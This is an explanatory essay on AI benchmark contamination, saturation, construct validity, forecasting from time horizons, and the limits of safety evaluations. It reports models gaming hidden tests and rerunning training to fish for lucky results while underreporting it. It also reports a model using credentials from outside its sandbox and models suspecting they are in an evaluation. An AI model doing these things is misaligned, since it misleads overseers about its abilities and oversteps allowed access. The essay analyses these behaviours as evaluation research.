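Some of these cases are more convincing than others. On a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are standard knowledge in choral writing, so the model might have filled them in itself. Its behavior on a task called "foodstuff-beta-activity" is harder to explain. The model had a physical reason to add a correction to its calculation but decided against it, citing a prohibition that appears nowhere in the task. The answer it submitted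 fell in the range that the hidden test accepts.

K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at launch, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, and Artificial Analysis got 67% in its own run, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An independent run guards against misreporting, but it can't correct for contamination, because the model has the same knowledge in every run. The hidden-rule studies don't measure how much of K3.1 Pro's score depends on contamination.

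### What exposure does to a score

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly by deliberately adding a test set to a model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for which the model has to write out a solution. With 10 copies or fewer, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, it jumped to near the maximum.

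The models had learned the text and not the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero. The benefit also faded in several other conditions:

- Further training on fresh text diluted the effect of the planted copies.
- Practice on MATH's separate training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorized.
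- More randomness in the choice of words hurt recitation, especially of long solutions, where one wrong word can throw the model off. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 cut accuracy about fortyfold.

The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. One hundred copies of the test made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, a share that accidental copies are unlikely to reach in a corpus of trillions of words. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of about 100 may not apply to models larger than these.

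In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) studied contamination in later training, using models with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters. Each task offers four values to insert into a piece of code, and the right one depends on an arbitrary private fact that the model can't work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Singh could then compare results on the same task with and without exposure.

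Without the facts, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the data fields were renamed. These gains come from one artificial training setup, so they aren't an estimate for commercial models.

Rewording had different effects in the two experiments because they leaked different kinds of information. Schaeffer and colleagues' models memorized strings of text, which were useless once the text changed, while Singh's models learned a fact about each task that was just as useful after rewording. The `edit_only` parameter and the hidden rules of Terminal-Bench are facts of this kind. Rewording a benchmark would expose a model that recites solutions, but it could miss one that has learned what the tests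 check.

### Can outsiders detect it?

The most obvious way to find out whether a model was trained on test items is to search its training data for them, but few companies let outsiders do this. Exact searches also miss paraphrases and translations. Other methods need only the model. One checks whether the model assigns the test text unusually high probability, but plain, formulaic text can score high even if the model never trained on it. Another gives the model half a question and asks for the rest, but the first half may make the rest easy to guess.

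The continuation test avoids that problem because the prompt contains no part of the item being checked. It can still give false positives on WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. All four base models "recited" 12.6% to 14.4% of it, probably because a model that sees one sentence can guess the other. The test can also miss items that were in the training data, since a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it. Also, many companies don't release their base models.

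*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested methods for detecting whether a model had trained on benchmark questions. The models tested had been through several stages of later training, as most commercial models have. The methods solved only 201 of 335 detection challenges, or 60%. Benchmarks are too small to give some statistical methods enough data. One method still worked when it could compare the benchmark with similar questions that the model had definitely never seen, but such questions may not exist for an old public benchmark. The study concludes that open records of the training data are the most reliable evidence that a benchmark score is clean, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

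## Do rising scores show real ability, and can forecasts and safety claims rest on them?

A benchmark can become useless even if no questions leak, because models get too good at it. If the five best models all score between 97% and 98%, buyers can't tell which is best, and forecasters can't tell how much better next year's models are. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are close but far below that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation. Five models stuck at 30% haven't mastered the benchmark, and a better training method could separate them again.

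### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap between their scores is large compared with chance variation, the index is close to 0.

The standard error depends on the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues use √n in place of n, so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions don't dominate the results. This choice matters a lot. Take an invented benchmark of 500 questions, on which the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth-best 78.0%:

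| Sample size in the formula | Standard error | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| √500, or about 22 | 12.1 points | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 2.6 points | 1.14 | 0.28 |

On the paper's scale, the first result is "very high" saturation and the second is "low". Even with the full sample size, the formula probably overestimates the noise, because it treats the two models' mistakes as independent when models tend to fail on the same questions.

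Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they count as high. If the index used n instead of √n, each benchmark's index would fall unless its top models were exactly tied, so fewer benchmarks would qualify. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same band, out of five, after this change. Their order changes much less (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting saturated ones. It also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

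High saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the saturation formula.

Private test sets gave no clear protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have missed a large benefit. A hidden test will still saturate once models are good at what it tests. The main reason to hide questions is to keep them out of training data, which is hard. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the company may log them.

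Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but only if the benchmark measures what its name suggests.

### What do the scores measure?

Critics say most benchmarks haven't been shown to measure real ability. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. They assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of it. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

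A benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues the point, so these figures show how little developers have checked, not how many benchmarks fail. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Similarly, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) explains that a high score on medical exam questions doesn't show that a model has a doctor's expertise, because exams cover a small part of a doctor's job. Bean and colleagues' review stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

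Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper and the study that gave old and new models equal practice, accepts the criticisms of benchmarks but still defends them. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet, although textbooks told them to lock the sets away. Yet the methods that won on ImageNet also won elsewhere. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images made as unlike ImageNet as possible, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures don't carry over between datasets as the ranking did, so Hardt concludes that the ranking is the useful product of a benchmark.

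He thinks language models have put this in danger. Developers now train on different data, so a worse model can rank higher because its training prepared it more for the test. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on five tasks, and model A beats model B on three of them. A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. If a weaker model, C, joins and comes last on those three tasks but between B and A on the other two, A's average rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither model has changed.

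Hardt's last worry is that people are running out of ways to grade models whose knowledge exceeds their own. AI judges favor their own answers. When the judge is no better than the model it grades, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers with trusted grades would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view that benchmarks are broken "but not unfixable".

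Hardt argues convincingly that benchmark competitions have been able to pick out better methods even when their scores were poor measures of ability. But this doesn't show how capable the winner is, and the best evidence on that comes from sources other than benchmarks.

### Evidence from outside benchmarks

A model can't memorize the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had to complete a proof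 that didn't exist in any training data.

Famous proofs are selected successes, so they show what AI can do at its best but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI provided a broader sample in October, when it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, and these problems were much harder than those in most benchmarks.

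Results in AI research are weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains outside the scope of the task. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

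Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs so that luck would produce a good one. This is regressional Goodhart again, but this time the model did the selecting. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better but still fell short of the original. Astra got the top score by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it, so its result is weak evidence about its ability to invent. The result does suggest that carrying out a known idea was hard for these models too. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

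Other tests of open-ended work support the same conclusion. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

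Much of this contrast probably comes from how easily a computer can check the work. A proof checker reliably rejects bad proofs, so agents can fail thousands of times and still find a correct one. Developers can also train models on such tasks by rewarding every answer that passes. An experiment with a new training method gives noisy feedback, and nobody has an automatic check for whether an evaluation is useful. The rise in mathematics and programming scores therefore reflects a large gain in real ability, even if contamination inflates some scores, but it is much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgment.

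### Can forecasts rest on the trend?

As with Lucas's economic models, a forecaster may correctly predict next year's benchmark score but misjudge what an AI model with that score can do.

Many forecasts use METR's time horizon. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. These units are easier to grasp than a percentage, but equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart doesn't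 mean ability has grown at a steady pace.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) makes the broader objection that scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A one-point gain may be a tiny improvement or a huge one. Hardt's rankings are enough for choosing a model, but judging whether progress is speeding up requires a scale on which equal gains in score represent equal gains in ability.

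Leaked answers make progress look faster than it is, while score ceilings can make it look slower. For example, if each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last, scores could go from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5, even though the error rate keeps halving. If a tenth of the tasks are broken and no model can pass them, scores level off below 90%, which makes it look even more as if progress has stopped. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found both leaked answers and broken tasks, so it was unclear whether the scores overstated or understated progress overall.

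Ceilings also make forecasts harder to check. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The leader at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval includes both almost no progress since Opus 4.5 and a time horizon already far above her forecast for December.

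Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark-based forecasts have been too high. He compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI and Google data on how well their models do the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The 80% standard accounts for part of this gap. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible or badly specified, even a perfect model can't succeed more than 80% of the time. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. OpenAI's agents do much better when the required success rate is lower. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up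 from 23% in March.

Naam finds that from June to October the internal time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. This is weak evidence, since it covers only four months at one company. Forecasters could correct for a constant ratio between benchmark and workplace results by dividing by it. But if the gap keeps growing, it will be the kind of shift that Lucas warned about, and a better fit to past scores won't correct for it.

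### Can safety claims rest on test results?

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. A low score on tests of those abilities is then evidence that weaker safeguards are enough. A high score brings the developer extra cost and delay, which reverses the usual incentive to raise scores. Contamination matters less, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The serious errors are those that lower the score, such as broken tasks, a weak attempt to get the model's best performance, or a model that deliberately underperforms.

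These tests saturate too. A model that fails an easy biology exam probably can't guide someone through making a weapon, but one that passes may or may not be able to, so the exam no longer supports a claim of safety. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer clearly rule out the danger, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold.

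Regulators also rely on benchmarks more than they used to, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025), a review of about 100 studies. But some safety benchmarks have mostly measured general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Several safety benchmarks closely tracked the capability score, including TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model. Results on other safety benchmarks, such as some for social bias, had little connection with capability.

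*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tests honesty separately from knowledge. It asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. A rising score on a test like TruthfulQA may therefore show only that models know more, not that they are less likely to lie to a user when they have a reason to.

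In newer safety tests, evaluators often give an agent a realistic job and watch what it does. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low, but said Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute separately tested a pre-release version and found that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

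Two models with the same safety test result can behave differently in real use. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it classifies as likely tests and 30% of all other runs. During testing, it classifies 96% of runs as likely tests, so its overall rate is 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30%, or about 3.1%. A second model that misbehaves 3.1% of the time in both kinds of run would get the same result. In real use, where the first model might rarely classify a run as a likely test, it would misbehave almost ten times as often as the second.

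Anthropic's figures don't show that Mythos 5.2 is like the first model, and the fall from 39% may be a real improvement. Testers could try to find out by looking only at runs in which the model doesn't say it suspects a test. In the invented case, 40 of 1,000 runs would qualify. The first model would misbehave in about 12 of them and the second in about one, which is an easy difference to spot. But this method works only if the model writes down its suspicions. If it can suspect a test without mentioning it, that may be why it behaves well in those 40 runs.
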